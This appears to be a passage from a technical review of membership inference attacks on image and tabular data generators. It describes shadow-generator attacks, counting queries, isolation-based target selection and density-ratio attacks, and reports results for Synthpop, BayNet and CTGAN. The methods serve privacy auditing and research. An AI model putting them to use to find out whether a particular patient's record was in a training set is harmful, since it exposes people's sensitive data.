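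Stadler and colleagues explain why attacking a generator is harder than attacking a classifier. A classifier returns a short confidence vector, but a generator's training records shape a probability distribution over every possible combination of values. A table with 15 columns of ten possible values each has 10^15 combinations. The attacker sees only one random sample from this distribution. Two tables from the same trained generator differ by chance, often by more than any single training record could account for.

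### Early attacks on image generators

Most of the early work concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs) that produce images. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into artificial images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these from the training images. The discriminator gives any image a score that is high if the image looks like training data, and this score is the nearest equivalent to a classifier's confidence.

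*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) presented the first membership inference attacks on generative models. The white-box attacker has the discriminator, perhaps from a data breach, and knows that n of the candidate images are members. They score every candidate with the discriminator and label the n highest-scoring images as members. The black-box attacker can only draw images from the generator, so they train another GAN on these images and use its discriminator instead. If the attacked generator overfits, its output should resemble its training images closely enough for the substitute discriminator to give those training images high scores too. The best results took 1.6 million generated images.

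The table gives the share of the named images that were members. In the last column, the attacker also knows the status of 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members.

| Images | Members | Guessing | Real discriminator | Generated images only | Generated images and partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,323 | 10% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6,000 | 10% | 100% | 37% | 58% |
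| Retinas | about 17,500 | 20% | 95% | 22% | 81% |

The discriminators had nearly memorised their training images. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) points out that a discriminator can leak membership even when the generator generalises well. But an attacker will rarely have access to one. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) notes that developers normally discard the discriminator after training because it has no further use.

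With generated images alone, the membership advantage was about 0.33 on the faces and 0.30 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.03 on the retinas, the one medical dataset.

Hayes and colleagues also tried a shadow model and reported in an appendix that it failed. They trained it on a tenth of the face generator's training images, then trained the attacker's GAN on a mix of output from the shadow model and the face generator. Only 18% of the images this attacker identified as members were members, a lower share than without the shadow model. The result is weak evidence against shadow models in general, because this attacker never compared generators trained with and without a particular record.

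Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, found a way to do without the second GAN. Their Monte Carlo attack draws n images g₁, …, gₙ from the generator and scores a candidate x by the share that fall within some distance r of it:

f(x) = (1/n) × (number of gᵢ with d(gᵢ, x) ≤ r).

If a high share of the generated images lie within distance r of a candidate, the candidate is more likely to be a member. The attack's success depends heavily on the distance measure d. The version that worked best compresses each image to a few dozen numbers before comparing images. The attacker then sets r so that half of the candidates have at least one generated image within that distance.

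Guessing whether a single record was in the training data would be right 50% of the time. Even with a million generated images, the attack was right only 51.6% of the time against a GAN trained on pictures of clothing and 51.3% against one trained on CIFAR-10. It did better against variational autoencoders (VAEs), generators that learn to compress each training record and rebuild it. Its accuracy was 59.9% against a VAE trained on 6,000 handwritten digits, but fell to 50.8% when the VAE was trained on 24,000.

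Hilprecht and colleagues had more success with groups of records. They imagined a regulator who suspects that a company trained on data it had no right to use. The regulator has two sets of 100 records, one of members and one of non-members, and must decide which is which. The same attack chose correctly 70% of the time for the clothing GAN and almost every time for the VAE trained on 6,000 digits. Pooling 100 records can reveal a signal that is too faint to identify one person, which helps a regulator but not an insurer who wants to learn about a particular patient.

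Chen and colleagues used a simpler score, the distance from the target to the nearest generated image. They compared attackers with different levels of access. The weakest only collects generated images, a stronger one can also choose the generator's random inputs, and an even stronger one has the generator's parameters. More access made the attack more accurate. The weakest attacker reached an AUC above 0.95 when the generator was trained on 512 faces or fewer. With 20,000 training faces, it was barely better than chance against two of the four generators tested.

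They also noticed that some faces are easy for any generator to imitate, so a close match may only mean that the face is ordinary. To correct for this, the attacker trains a reference generator on other data and subtracts the target's distance to that generator's nearest image. LiRA later made a similar correction for classifiers. The adjustment improved the attack in every setting, but a single reference generator can only show how closely a model reproduces the target without having trained on it.

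Stadler and colleagues concluded from this work that black-box attacks on single records perform only slightly better than guessing. That is fair for the GANs with large training sets but understates the results for faces and CIFAR-10. Either way, these averages were poor evidence that synthetic tables are safe, because they came from images and could hide a few badly exposed records, and because none of the attackers had learned how a particular record affects a generator's output.

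### Training shadow generators

To learn that, the attacker has to train generators with and without the record. Stadler and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, the number n of training records and the number m of rows in the release, and has reference data that may overlap with the real training data. The attack on one target record goes as follows.

1. Draw several training sets of n records from the reference data, leaving out the target.
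2. Train a shadow generator on each set.
3. Draw several synthetic tables of m rows from each shadow generator and label them "out".
4. Add the target record to each of the same training sets, train new shadow generators, draw tables from them in the same way and label these "in".
5. Reduce every table to a list of numbers, called features.
6. Train an attack classifier to tell "in" from "out" by these features.
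7. Compute the same features for the real release and apply the attack classifier to them.

In the main experiments, each training set and each synthetic release had 1,000 records, the reference data had 10,000, and the attacker trained on ten shadow models. The attack classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Two other common types of classifier gave similar results.

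Because steps 1 and 4 use the same training sets, each "in" generator is paired with an "out" generator whose training data differs only by the target record. But this makes the "in" sets one record larger, whereas in the membership game a random record takes the target's place. Meeus, Guépin and colleagues follow the game more closely in *Achilles' Heels* (2023). They draw sets of n − 1 records, add the target to half of them and a random record to the other half, and train a shadow generator on each. They also use far more sets, 4,000 for each target.

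The method resembles the one Shokri and colleagues used in 2017, but the attack classifier now classifies a whole synthetic dataset instead of a model's response to one record.

This greatly increases the compute needed for each labelled example. Each shadow model in the shopping experiment supplied 20,000 examples, one per query, but a shadow generator supplies only one for each table the attacker draws from it. Drawing extra tables takes little compute, but they all reflect the same training set, so the attack classifier cannot learn from them how releases vary from one training set to another.

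Each target record also needs its own attack classifier. The classifier for purchase style 37 worked for any shopper with that style, but here "in" means "made with this patient's record", so a classifier trained to detect one patient can't be used for another. The attacker can reuse "out" generators whose training sets do not contain the new target, but has to train new "in" generators. LiRA also builds a separate test for each record, but it doesn't need new shadow models for each one because the attacker can query every shadow classifier about every record.

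Meeus and colleagues needed between 1.5 and 6 hours of computation per record, even with training sets of only 1,000 records. Testing all 1,000 would have taken up to 250 days. This computation gives the attacker a test tailored to the target record, which the original attack on classifiers lacked.

### Summaries of the whole table

Most of the later improvements concern step 5. A table with 1,000 rows and 15 columns has 15,000 entries, most of which have nothing to do with the target. An attack classifier given all of them would need a huge number of examples to learn which ones mattered, so Stadler and colleagues tried three ways of summarising a table.

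The simplest feature set records the mean, median and variance of each numerical column, and the number of distinct categories, the most common category and the least common category of each categorical column. This summarizes the 15 columns of the Adult census data in 45 features. The histogram features count how often each value occurs in each column, after sorting numerical values into 25 or 45 bins, depending on the dataset. The correlation features measure how strongly each pair of columns is correlated. The attacker first gives each category its own column of zeros and ones so that categorical data can be included.

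A feature is only useful if the target record changes it noticeably and the generator reproduces that change in the released data. Suppose the average bill of 1,000 hospital patients is $40,000, and one of them is replaced by the target, whose bill was $4 million. The average rises by about $4,000. If the generator reproduces the average, the attacker may be able to detect the rise. If the data holder caps large bills before training, this signal disappears, although the patient might still stand out because of a rare diagnosis. A patient with an ordinary bill would hardly change the average.

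A data holder cannot easily predict which features will make an attack succeed. One of the generators in these experiments draws every column independently, which should destroy correlations between columns. Yet on the Adult data, an attack using correlation features still exposed some people. Stadler and colleagues suggest that strong correlations in the real data probably survive independent sampling, but this is hard to accept because independent sampling removes them.

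A more likely explanation is how the attacker computes the features. The attacker gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. The correlation between two categories of the same variable, such as "married" and "widowed", then depends only on how common each is. The correlation features therefore contain much of the same information as the histograms, even if the generator has removed every relationship between variables. This would explain why the correlation features work against such a generator, but not why they did better than the histograms on the Adult data.

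### Counting queries aimed at the target

All three summaries are the same whoever the target is. The attack classifier has to discover for itself which averages or frequencies the target affects. Houssiau and colleagues instead built the features from the target's own values. They choose a random subset of the columns and count the synthetic rows that match the target on all of them. For a target record t, a synthetic table S and a subset of columns A, the counting query is

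Q_A(S) = number of rows x in S with x_a = t_a for every column a in A.

They divide this count by the number of rows, which makes no difference if all the tables are the same size.

Suppose the target is a widowed man in his twenties who works in farming. One query counts the widowed people in their twenties, another the men who work in farming, and another the widowed farm workers of any age or sex. Meeus and colleagues used a census sample with 17 columns, which have 2^17, or 131,072, possible subsets, each of which defines one query. They chose 100,000 of these subsets at random and gave the counts to a random forest.

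Using the subset that contains every column, the attacker counts exact copies of the target. A copy does not prove that the target was a member, because a generator can produce a common combination of values by chance. Houssiau and colleagues stress that a match is a privacy problem only if it is more likely when the target was in the training data. The shadow tables let the attacker compare how often matches occur with and without the target. The other subsets let the attacker detect a target whose record the generator never copied.

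In a test on a single target from the census data, using a differentially private generator with ε = 10, counting queries reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the attack of Stadler and colleagues. The attacker knew the other 499 training records exactly and only had to decide whether the last one was the target or a particular alternative record. One target is not much evidence, but Meeus and colleagues later found that counting queries consistently beat other methods in their experiments, where the attacker had only reference data.

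Exact matching does not suit continuous columns such as income, where even similar people rarely have the same value. Meeus and colleagues therefore count rows whose value is less than or equal to the target's. If the target is a widowed farm worker who earns £14,200, the query counts widowed farm workers who earn £14,200 or less. The income condition narrows the group well for a target with a low income, but hardly at all for one with a very high income, since nearly every row meets it.

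### How much can one count reveal?

If the generator preserves a count, Meeus and colleagues expect that count to be about 1 higher, on average, when the target is in the training data. Whether the attacker can detect this difference depends on how many other people share the target's values.

Take an invented release of 1,000 rows made from 1,000 real records. Suppose that k of the other 999 real records match the target on the columns of one query, and that the generator produces matching rows at the same rate as they occur in its training data. The synthetic count then averages k without the target and k + 1 with it, ignoring the small chance that the record in the target's place also matches. The count varies around this average because the generator draws its rows at random. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of uncommon events, describes this variation. With an average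 of λ, the probability of a count of c is

Pr(c) = e^(−λ) × λ^c / c!.

The attacker's best rule is to guess "in" whenever the count reaches a certain threshold.

| Others who match | Average count without target | Average count with target | Guess "in" from a count of | True positive rate | False positive rate | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
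| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 200 | 201 | 201 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

If nobody else matches, a single matching row in the synthetic data proves that the target was a member. The attacker still misses 37% of the time, because the generator produces no matching row. If 200 others match, the number of matching rows varies by about 14 in either direction by chance, so one extra person is almost impossible to notice.

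More synthetic rows would help the attacker. If the holder published 10,000 rows from the same generator, the averages of 2 and 3 would become 20 and 30, and the attacker's advantage would rise from 0.25 to about 0.69. So it matters whether the attacker can draw extra records from the holder's trained generator, as Guépin and colleagues allow.

The table also assumes that the attacker knows exactly how many other training records match. An attacker with only reference data can estimate how common the combination is in the population, but not how many people with it are in this training set. A count of 3 could then mean that the target and two others are members, or that three others are members and the target is not.

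Suppose the number of other matches also follows a Poisson distribution. If it averages 2, the best advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.21. If it averages 200, the advantage falls from 0.03 to 0.02. The attacker also can no longer be sure that a very rare combination belongs only to the target. If they expect an average of half a match among the other records, the advantage is 0.46, compared with 0.63 if they were certain there were none. The attacker in Houssiau and colleagues' test knew all the other records, so they did not face this uncertainty. Such an attacker is useful for checking a generator's worst case, but an outsider would probably do less well with the same features.

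### Why many counts are better than one

A single count may be ambiguous, but the target raises many counts at once. Suppose that four queries each have an average of 2 without the target and 3 with it, and that their random errors are independent. The total then averages 8 without the target and 12 with it. Guessing "in" when the total is at least 10 gives an advantage of 0.47, nearly twice that of one query.

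Real queries overlap, so the gain is smaller than this calculation suggests. A query for widowed farm workers also counts every synthetic row that matches a query for widowed farm workers in their twenties, so an extra row produced by chance can raise both counts. A hundred thousand queries therefore provide far fewer than a hundred thousand independent pieces of evidence.

Overlap between the counted groups can also be useful. If a release has unusually many farm workers, the attacker should expect more widowed farm workers too, whether or not the target was a member, so the first count helps the attacker interpret the second. The attack classifier can learn such adjustments from the shadow tables, without the attacker having to work them out.

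The attack can also learn which counts the generator preserves. A generator that models only pairs of columns may accurately reproduce the number of widowed farm workers but not the number who are also in their twenties and live in Wales. The first count would then rise by about 1 when the target is a member, while the second might barely change. Another generator might produce several rows that resemble the target when the target is a member. Meeus and colleagues expect this kind of local effect, in which more rows share some of the target's values.

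### Learning the features

Counting queries still restrict the attack classifier to features that a researcher designed. Meeus and colleagues built an alternative, target attention, in which a neural network learns its own features from the synthetic rows. It uses the attention mechanism found in language models, which computes how much weight to give each part of the input.

The attacker first merges identical rows, noting how often each occurs, and measures how far each distinct row is from the target. Only the 100 nearest are kept. A small network converts each of these rows, and the target record itself, into a list of 20 numbers. From these lists, the model computes a score s_j for how relevant row j is to the target and a vector v_j that summarises the row's contents. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

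w_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_100)),

and adds up the weighted vectors, w_1v_1 + … + w_100v_100. The result is a single vector of 15 numbers that describes the whole table from the target's point of view. A final small network turns this into a probability of membership. The attacker trains all these parts together on the labelled shadow tables, so the features adapt to whatever best separates "in" from "out".

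The table compares target attention with counting queries on the ten records in each dataset that Meeus and colleagues expected to be easiest to detect. Synthpop uses decision trees to generate each synthetic row one column at a time, and BayNet is a Bayesian network.

| Data | Generator | Mean AUC, counting queries | Mean AUC, target attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK census | Synthpop | 0.879 | 0.838 |
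| UK census | BayNet | 0.858 | 0.737 |
| Adult | Synthpop | 0.804 | 0.797 |
| Adult | BayNet | 0.810 | 0.763 |

The hand-designed features did better each time. Meeus and colleagues also chose targets in three other ways, making sixteen comparisons in all. Counting queries had the higher mean AUC in fourteen, target attention had the higher mean in one, and one was a tie.

These results do not rule out learned features. The researchers built target attention mainly to check whether their way of choosing vulnerable records would also work with a very different attack. The network was trained on only 4,000 labelled tables and used only the 100 nearest distinct rows, whereas a counting query covers the whole release. On randomly chosen records, the two methods performed almost equally well, and neither did much better than chance with BayNet on the census data. In that setting, the choice of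 target made far more difference than the choice of features.

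## Whose records can be detected in a synthetic release?

An attack that fails on most people can still be right almost every time about someone unusual. Stadler and colleagues showed this with records of Texas hospital stays and with the Adult census data. In each dataset, they attacked five people drawn at random and five hand-picked outliers, who had either a rare category or a number outside the range that covers 95% of its column. Of the Texas outliers, two had very high total charges, one had very high non-covered charges, and two had an unusually high risk of death and severity of illness.

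The releases came from BayNet, IndHist (which draws every column independently) and CTGAN (a generative adversarial network designed for tables). As before, each release had 1,000 rows and the attacker used ten shadow models.

Stadler and colleagues report the results as privacy gain, the drop in the attacker's membership advantage from the real data to the synthetic data. The advantage on the real data is always 1, so

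privacy gain = 1 − membership advantage on the synthetic data.

The attacker learns nothing about membership from the release when the gain is 1, while a gain of 0 means the target is no safer than if the holder had published the real data. In the coin-toss game, the attacker guesses correctly with probability 1 − gain/2, so at a gain of 0.8, 60% of the guesses are right.

The random targets had gains close to 1 in both datasets, but most of the outliers did not. When the attacker used only simple summaries of each column, such as its mean and variance, four of the five Texas outliers had an average gain below 0.8 with every generator. One of them had a gain below 0.005 when CTGAN generated the release, so the attacker was right more than 99.7% of the time, and the synthetic data protected that patient hardly more than publishing the hospital's own records would have.

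### Why different people were exposed each time

The attacker's success depended on both the generator and the features. When the attacker used simple summaries, three of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.3 under CTGAN, while under IndHist the best protected of those three had a gain of 0.77. Even under IndHist, the lowest gain on the Adult data fell from 0.64 when the attacker used simple summaries to less than 0.32 when the attacker used correlations, and a different person was most exposed in each attack.

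An attacker can detect a record only through features that the record shifts and the generator reproduces. The patient with the $4 million bill in the earlier example shifts the mean of one column, but an attacker who looks only at correlations may miss that patient. CTGAN learns during training which patterns to reproduce, so the data holder has no list of them to check.

Stadler and colleagues conclude that a data holder can hardly ever predict the minimum privacy gain, because that would require knowing both what the generator preserves and which features an attacker will choose. A holder can run the attack before publishing, but each result covers only the features tested. The measured gain is therefore an upper bound on a person's protection, since a stronger attack may exist.

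### Comparison with conventional sanitisation

Before synthetic data became popular, data holders usually published real rows edited to hide people's identities. Stadler and colleagues compared this approach with synthetic data on the Texas outliers, editing the real rows with a procedure described by NHS England. The procedure groups categories, coarsens dates and places, deletes rows with rare categories and caps numbers at the 95th percentile. It also enforces k-anonymity, which here requires at least ten people to share each combination of certain demographic values. The attacker first looked for a unique row matching the target and used the attack classifier if there was none.

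Sanitisation protected two of the five outlier patients well, with gains of at least 0.8 against every set of features, most likely because it tended to delete their rows. The other three had gains of 0.3 or less against at least one set. BayNet gave those three gains of at least 0.48 against every set, but it lowered the gain of one of the well-protected patients against correlations from 1 to 0.62.

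The synthetic table was therefore safer than the sanitised one when each is judged by its most exposed patient. Stadler and colleagues still argue that it did not offer a better trade-off, because it was less useful and its effects were harder to predict. A data holder can tell from the sanitisation rules which rows will be removed, but the protection from BayNet varied with the attack.

They measured usefulness in several ways. A classifier that predicted a patient's risk of death in five grades was 72.2% accurate when trained on the real data, 70.5% on the sanitised data and 68.0% on BayNet's. Simple statistics were distorted much more. The average accommodation charge was between $9,000 and $11,000 in the real samples, but between $218,000 and $232,000 in BayNet's tables.

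Most of that error came from the column limits that the researchers gave the generator. They had estimated these limits from other patients so that an extreme bill in the training data could not widen the range and reveal its presence. When they took the limits from the training data instead, the average error fell from $215,000 to $9,000, but outliers became much easier to detect. The choice of limits alone therefore determined much of the table's privacy and usefulness, and BayNet might have done better in a comparison that used better-chosen limits.

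Sanitisation also preserved the influence of unusual patients on predictions about similar ones. Adding one particular outlier to the real data changed the probability of a correct prediction by at least 0.3 for four of five test patients. The effect was the same in the sanitised data, but no more than 0.15 in BayNet's synthetic data. Researchers who want to use synthetic data to study rare cases would lose much of the information they need.

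The ranking of the two methods also depends on the attack. When Stadler and colleagues had the attacker guess a patient's length of stay from the other fields, BayNet gave almost complete protection, while sanitisation gave three of the five outliers a gain of 0.2 or less. For race, neither method showed much gain, but for at least one of the patients this was because the real data had hardly helped the attacker. A low gain on this kind of attack therefore does not always mean that a release is dangerous. Membership attacks are simpler to interpret, because an attacker with the real data can always tell whether a record is in it.

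### Finding isolated people before running an attack

Because each target needs hours of computation, a data holder can test only a few people and has to choose them well. Meeus and colleagues proposed choosing those who are least like anyone else in the data. Their vulnerability score is a record's average distance to its k nearest neighbours,

V_k(x) = (d(x, x₁) + … + d(x, x_k)) / k,

where x₁ to x_k are the k records closest to x. They used k = 5.

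The distance has to handle both categories and numbers. For two records x and y with F columns, of which F_cat are categorical and F_num numerical, it is

d(x, y) = 1 − (F_cat / F) × cos(h_x, h_y) − (F_num / F) × cos(c_x, c_y).

Here h is a list of zeros and ones that encodes the record's categories, and c is a list of its numeric values, with each column rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The function cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

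When every column is categorical, as in the UK census sample, the distance between two records is the share of columns in which they differ. Suppose a person's five nearest neighbours differ from them in 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 of the 17 columns. The average is 2.8, so the person's score is 2.8/17, or about 0.16. If five other records were identical to theirs, the score would be 0.

The numerical part uses cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between values and ignores their size, so two people count as identical on those columns if one's rescaled values are all double the other's. This weakness seems to do little harm. On the Adult data with Synthpop, the generator based on decision trees, two ordinary distance measures picked out records that were about as easy to detect as those picked out by cosine similarity. Varying k between 1 and 50 also made little difference.

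Meeus and colleagues compared their score with random choice and with two older rules. Stadler and colleagues had looked for a record with a single rare or extreme value. Houssiau and colleagues had multiplied the frequencies of all of a record's values and chosen the record with the lowest product. Each method selected ten people per dataset. The attacker again used counting queries and 4,000 shadow datasets per person, and the researchers tested the attack on 200 datasets. The table gives the mean AUC.

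| How the targets were chosen | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.732 | 0.535 | 0.613 | 0.618 |
| One rare or extreme value | 0.802 | 0.644 | 0.699 | 0.704 |
| Lowest product of frequencies | 0.790 | 0.731 | 0.742 | 0.787 |
| Greatest distance to neighbours | 0.879 | 0.858 | 0.804 | 0.810 |

BayNet leaks a lot about the ten most isolated people in the census, but a data holder who tested it on ten random people would conclude that it leaks almost nothing.

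Both older rules improve on random choice, but they miss unusual combinations of values. Neither being nineteen nor being widowed is rare, but very few people are both. The first rule misses such a person because it uses one column at a time. The second uses all the columns but treats them as independent, so it doesn't account for how rarely these two values occur together. It can also wrongly select someone with several uncommon values that usually occur together, and who therefore has many near neighbours. It still found more exposed people than the first rule in three of the four comparisons. The distance score beat the better of the two rules by an average of 0.072.

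One score worked with two different generators, even though Stadler and colleagues found that the exposed people change with the generator. This can happen because a person who is far from everyone else is unusual in many combinations of columns, and a generator is likely to preserve at least some of them. The attacker also has a much better chance of finding one of these combinations with a hundred thousand counting queries than with three fixed summaries. Exposure is still somewhat unpredictable. The ten isolated people in the census data were all about equally exposed, but on Adult with BayNet the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.11 from person to person. Meeus and colleagues did not test the score on generative adversarial networks.

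The results for random targets are less reassuring here than in the earlier experiment. If the attack's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.732 allows a membership advantage of about 0.34, or a privacy gain of only 0.66. Stadler and colleagues did not test Synthpop, and their attacker trained far fewer shadow models, so the near-perfect privacy gains they found for random targets may be partly due to a weak attack.

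Even so, neither experiment can show how many people in a typical release are badly exposed. The researchers chose the outliers because they expected the attack to work on them, and ten random people are too few to reveal a problem that affects one person in a hundred. The tests can, however, disprove a claim that everyone is safe. Meeus and colleagues argue that this claim is the one that matters legally, since the GDPR requires a holder to consider the protection of every person in the data.

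Deleting the most isolated people's records may not solve the problem. Meeus and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers in which removing the most vulnerable records made others more vulnerable, and they leave open whether the same happens with synthetic data.

### One dataset instead of many

The 200 test datasets for each target all contained different people, so the AUC is an average over many datasets the holder could have had. But the holder has only one, and whether a person stands out depends on who else is in it. A widowed farm worker in his twenties may be the only such person in one sample and one of three in another. In the earlier calculation with a single count, that difference changed the attacker's advantage from 0.63 to 0.25.

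Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, therefore measured risk within one fixed dataset. They trained Synthpop 500 times on the same 1,000 records from the Adult dataset, changing only the random seed, and another 500 times with the target's record replaced by that of a random other person. The attacker still had only separate reference data and used counting queries. They tested each of the 1,000 people as the target and compared the results with the usual test on resampled datasets.

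The two tests disagreed by more than 0.1 in AUC for 15% of the people, and by as much as 0.26. If an AUC above 0.8 counts as high risk, the usual test missed 94% of the people who were at high risk in the actual dataset. It also missed at least two-thirds of the high-risk people with BayNet and on the UK census. In later work, the same team measured the AUC of one Adult record in 15 datasets. It ranged from about 0.5 to about 0.8, while the usual test gave 0.62. The disagreement shrank as datasets grew but remained at 10,000 records.

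The 94% figure sounds worse than it is. Averaging over many datasets evens out extreme values, so few people will have an average above a high threshold. Someone with an AUC of 0.81 in the real dataset and 0.79 in the usual test also counts as missed. The usual test overestimates the risk for some people and underestimates it for others. In a sample of 500 people, the mean AUC was 0.60 in both tests, so the usual test estimates the overall risk fairly well but often misidentifies who is at risk.

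The same sample gives a rough estimate of how common high risk is. The AUC in the fixed dataset had a standard deviation of 0.09, so if it follows a bell curve, about 15 people in 1,000 would have an AUC above 0.8. This estimate applies to one dataset and one generator, but it is based on far more people than the earlier experiments were.

The fixed-dataset test is more relevant to a holder about to publish a particular table. It could in principle exaggerate what an outsider can do, because the AUC only measures whether the attack gives higher scores when the target is a member, and the best threshold might differ between datasets in ways an outsider cannot know. If this effect were large, the usual test would have had a lower mean AUC because it mixes datasets, but it did not.

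Guépin and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset and can therefore train shadow generators on those same records. Against the same 500 random targets, this attacker's mean AUC in the fixed dataset was 0.79, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary attacker. That is close to what the ordinary attacker achieved against the ten most isolated people in the Adult data. The difference almost disappeared under the usual test, where the stronger attacker's mean AUC was only 0.64.

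A data holder, who knows everyone in the data, can use this attack to measure how much of a person's safety depends on an outsider's ignorance of the other records. In this experiment, most of the ordinary people's safety depended on that ignorance.

### Which generators leak most?

The experiments so far cover only four generators. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine on 48 public datasets. Its attackers are no-box and train no shadow models, though most have reference data. Each attack tries to distinguish the training records of one release from records the generator never used, so its AUC is an average over both ordinary people and outliers. For each release, the researchers kept the highest score any attack achieved.

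RealTabFormer, which uses the same kind of neural network as a language model, leaked the most, with a mean AUC of 0.594. TabSyn, a diffusion model, followed with 0.569. CTGAN had 0.544, and the lowest score among generators without differential privacy was 0.538. These numbers are not comparable with the AUC of 0.858 that Meeus and colleagues found for BayNet, because they used a stronger attack and deliberately targeted exposed records.

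The generators that leaked most also tended to produce the most realistic data. This fits the explanation of the outlier results, since a generator that reproduces more of the patterns in its training data also leaves more traces of individual people in the release.

The absolute scores need more caution. Ward and colleagues report that between 2% and 5% of the training records were perfectly detectable, meaning that some attack ranked them above every non-member. But the best of many attacks will look good even if they all rank records at random. For a dataset of 1,000 records, the benchmark trains the generator on 800 and uses 100 as non-members. With ten unrelated attacks that ranked these records at random, the highest AUC would be about 0.55 on average, and the highest share of members ranked above every non-member would be about 3%. The effect is smaller in the benchmark because the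 real attacks resemble each other and many of the datasets are larger, but some of the apparent leakage is probably due to chance.

The same problem affects the finding that smaller training sets leak more. The correlation between training set size and AUC was −0.24, but a small dataset both exposes people more and makes it more likely that an attack gets a high AUC by chance. The ranking of the generators is more reliable because every generator was tested with the same datasets and attacks.

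Ward and colleagues also tested a popular shortcut, which measures whether synthetic records lie closer to the training data than to other real records. Its correlation with the best AUC was only 0.225, so it is a poor substitute for running attacks.

Running a single attack is also not enough. The most successful attack in the benchmark had the highest AUC in only a quarter of the releases, and every other attack had the highest in at least one. An outsider cannot know in advance which attack will work best on a given table. Ward and Wang (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, found that combining the scores of several attacks was safer than relying on any single one. The combination needs no examples of known members.

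## Can the attack work with less data, less knowledge and less computing?

To run the standard attack, an attacker must have real records from the right population, know the data holder's algorithm and train thousands of shadow generators for each person. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) reports that Meeus and colleagues needed 75,000 real records in total to test the attack on training sets of 1,000 people. A country may not have that many patients with a given disease. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) explains that developers of generators rarely use membership attacks to evaluate them, because the attacks either depend on unrealistic settings or are too weak to show which generators are riskier.

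Computing time is a bigger obstacle for data holders than for attackers. Testing 1,000 people could take a holder 250 days, while an insurer testing one patient needs only a few hours. Reference data and knowledge of the algorithm are harder for an outsider to get.

### Attacks without real reference data

A synthetic table resembles the population it came from, so an attacker with no real records might use the table itself as reference data. Guépin and colleagues tested this with Synthpop and BayNet on the UK census and Adult data. They used counting queries to attack the ten most isolated people in each dataset, and compared four scenarios.

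| Scenario | Source of the shadow training sets | Average accuracy | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | Real reference data | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| Black-box | 20,000 records drawn from the holder's trained generator | 65.5% | 0.31 |
| Published | Records from a second generator, which the attacker trains on the release | 62.8% | 0.26 |
| Upper bound | 20,000 records from a generator that never saw the target | 85.8% | 0.72 |

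In the "published" scenario, the attacker runs the holder's algorithm on the 1,000 released rows and samples new rows from the resulting generator. The new rows replace the reference data, and the rest of the attack is unchanged.

Without real reference data, the attacker's advantage falls by about half. The remaining advantage is still a real leak, but it is an average over people chosen because they were easy to detect. The attacker also still knows the training algorithm and the target's full record, so this is not a no-box attack, and Guépin and colleagues are not quite right to describe the attacker as having no information beyond the release.

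The attack was about as accurate when the attacker drew 5,000 rows from the holder's generator as when it drew 100,000. In the earlier calculation, more synthetic rows helped the attacker, but here the attacker used the extra rows only to build shadow training sets and still applied the attack classifier to just 1,000 rows of the generator's output. Guépin and colleagues suggest applying the classifier to many batches of output and combining the results, but they did not test this.

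The attack also takes more computing without real data. An attacker with reference data can train one attack classifier for a target and use it on any release made with the same algorithm. When the shadow data come from the release itself, each release needs its own shadow generators. Testing one target on 100 releases, with 2,000 shadow generators for each, therefore takes 200,000 shadow generators.

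### Double counting

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from what Guépin and colleagues call double counting. Suppose that nobody else in the data matches the widowed farm worker in his twenties, and that the generator produces exactly as many matching rows as its training data contain.

1. If he is not a member, the release has no matching row, and neither do the shadow training sets built from it. The attacker adds him to half of them. The attack classifier learns that no matching row means "out" and one means "in". The release has none, so the attacker correctly guesses "out".
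2. If he is a member, the release has one matching row. The shadow training sets built from it therefore already contain one on average, before the attacker adds him to half of them. The attack classifier learns that one matching row means "out" and two mean "in". The release has one, so the attacker wrongly guesses "out".

Real generators are noisier than this, but they have the same problem. When the target is a member, all the shadow data contains traces of his record, including the half meant to represent releases made without him.

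The upper-bound scenario measures the effect. Whenever the target was a member, the researchers gave the attacker samples from a different generator, trained on the same records but with another person in place of the target. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 85.8%. No outsider could do this, because it requires the holder's real data. An outsider could delete the synthetic rows closest to the target before building the shadow sets, but Guépin and colleagues warn that this might distort the data and leave it for future work.

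The upper bound is 8.7 percentage points higher than the result with real reference data. Guépin and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data may represent the original distribution better than the reference data did. A more likely reason is that the synthetic records reflect the 999 other people in this particular training set. The attacker can use reference data to estimate how many people usually match the target, but samples from a generator trained on those 999 people help the attacker estimate how many of them actually do. Knowing the other records also helped the attacker greatly in the team's later experiment with a fixed dataset.

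### Comparing densities

An attacker who does not know the algorithm can look for places where overfitting has made the synthetic records suspiciously crowded. Van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, turned this into an attack called DOMIAS. It scores a target record x by the ratio

score(x) = p_S(x) / p_R(x),

where p_S(x) is the density of synthetic records around x and p_R(x) is the density of reference records there. One way to estimate a density is to place a small bell curve on every record and add the curves up. A ratio of 3 means that records like the target's are three times as common in the release as in the population. Dividing by p_R keeps the attacker from mistaking ordinary people, who have many lookalikes in any table, for members.

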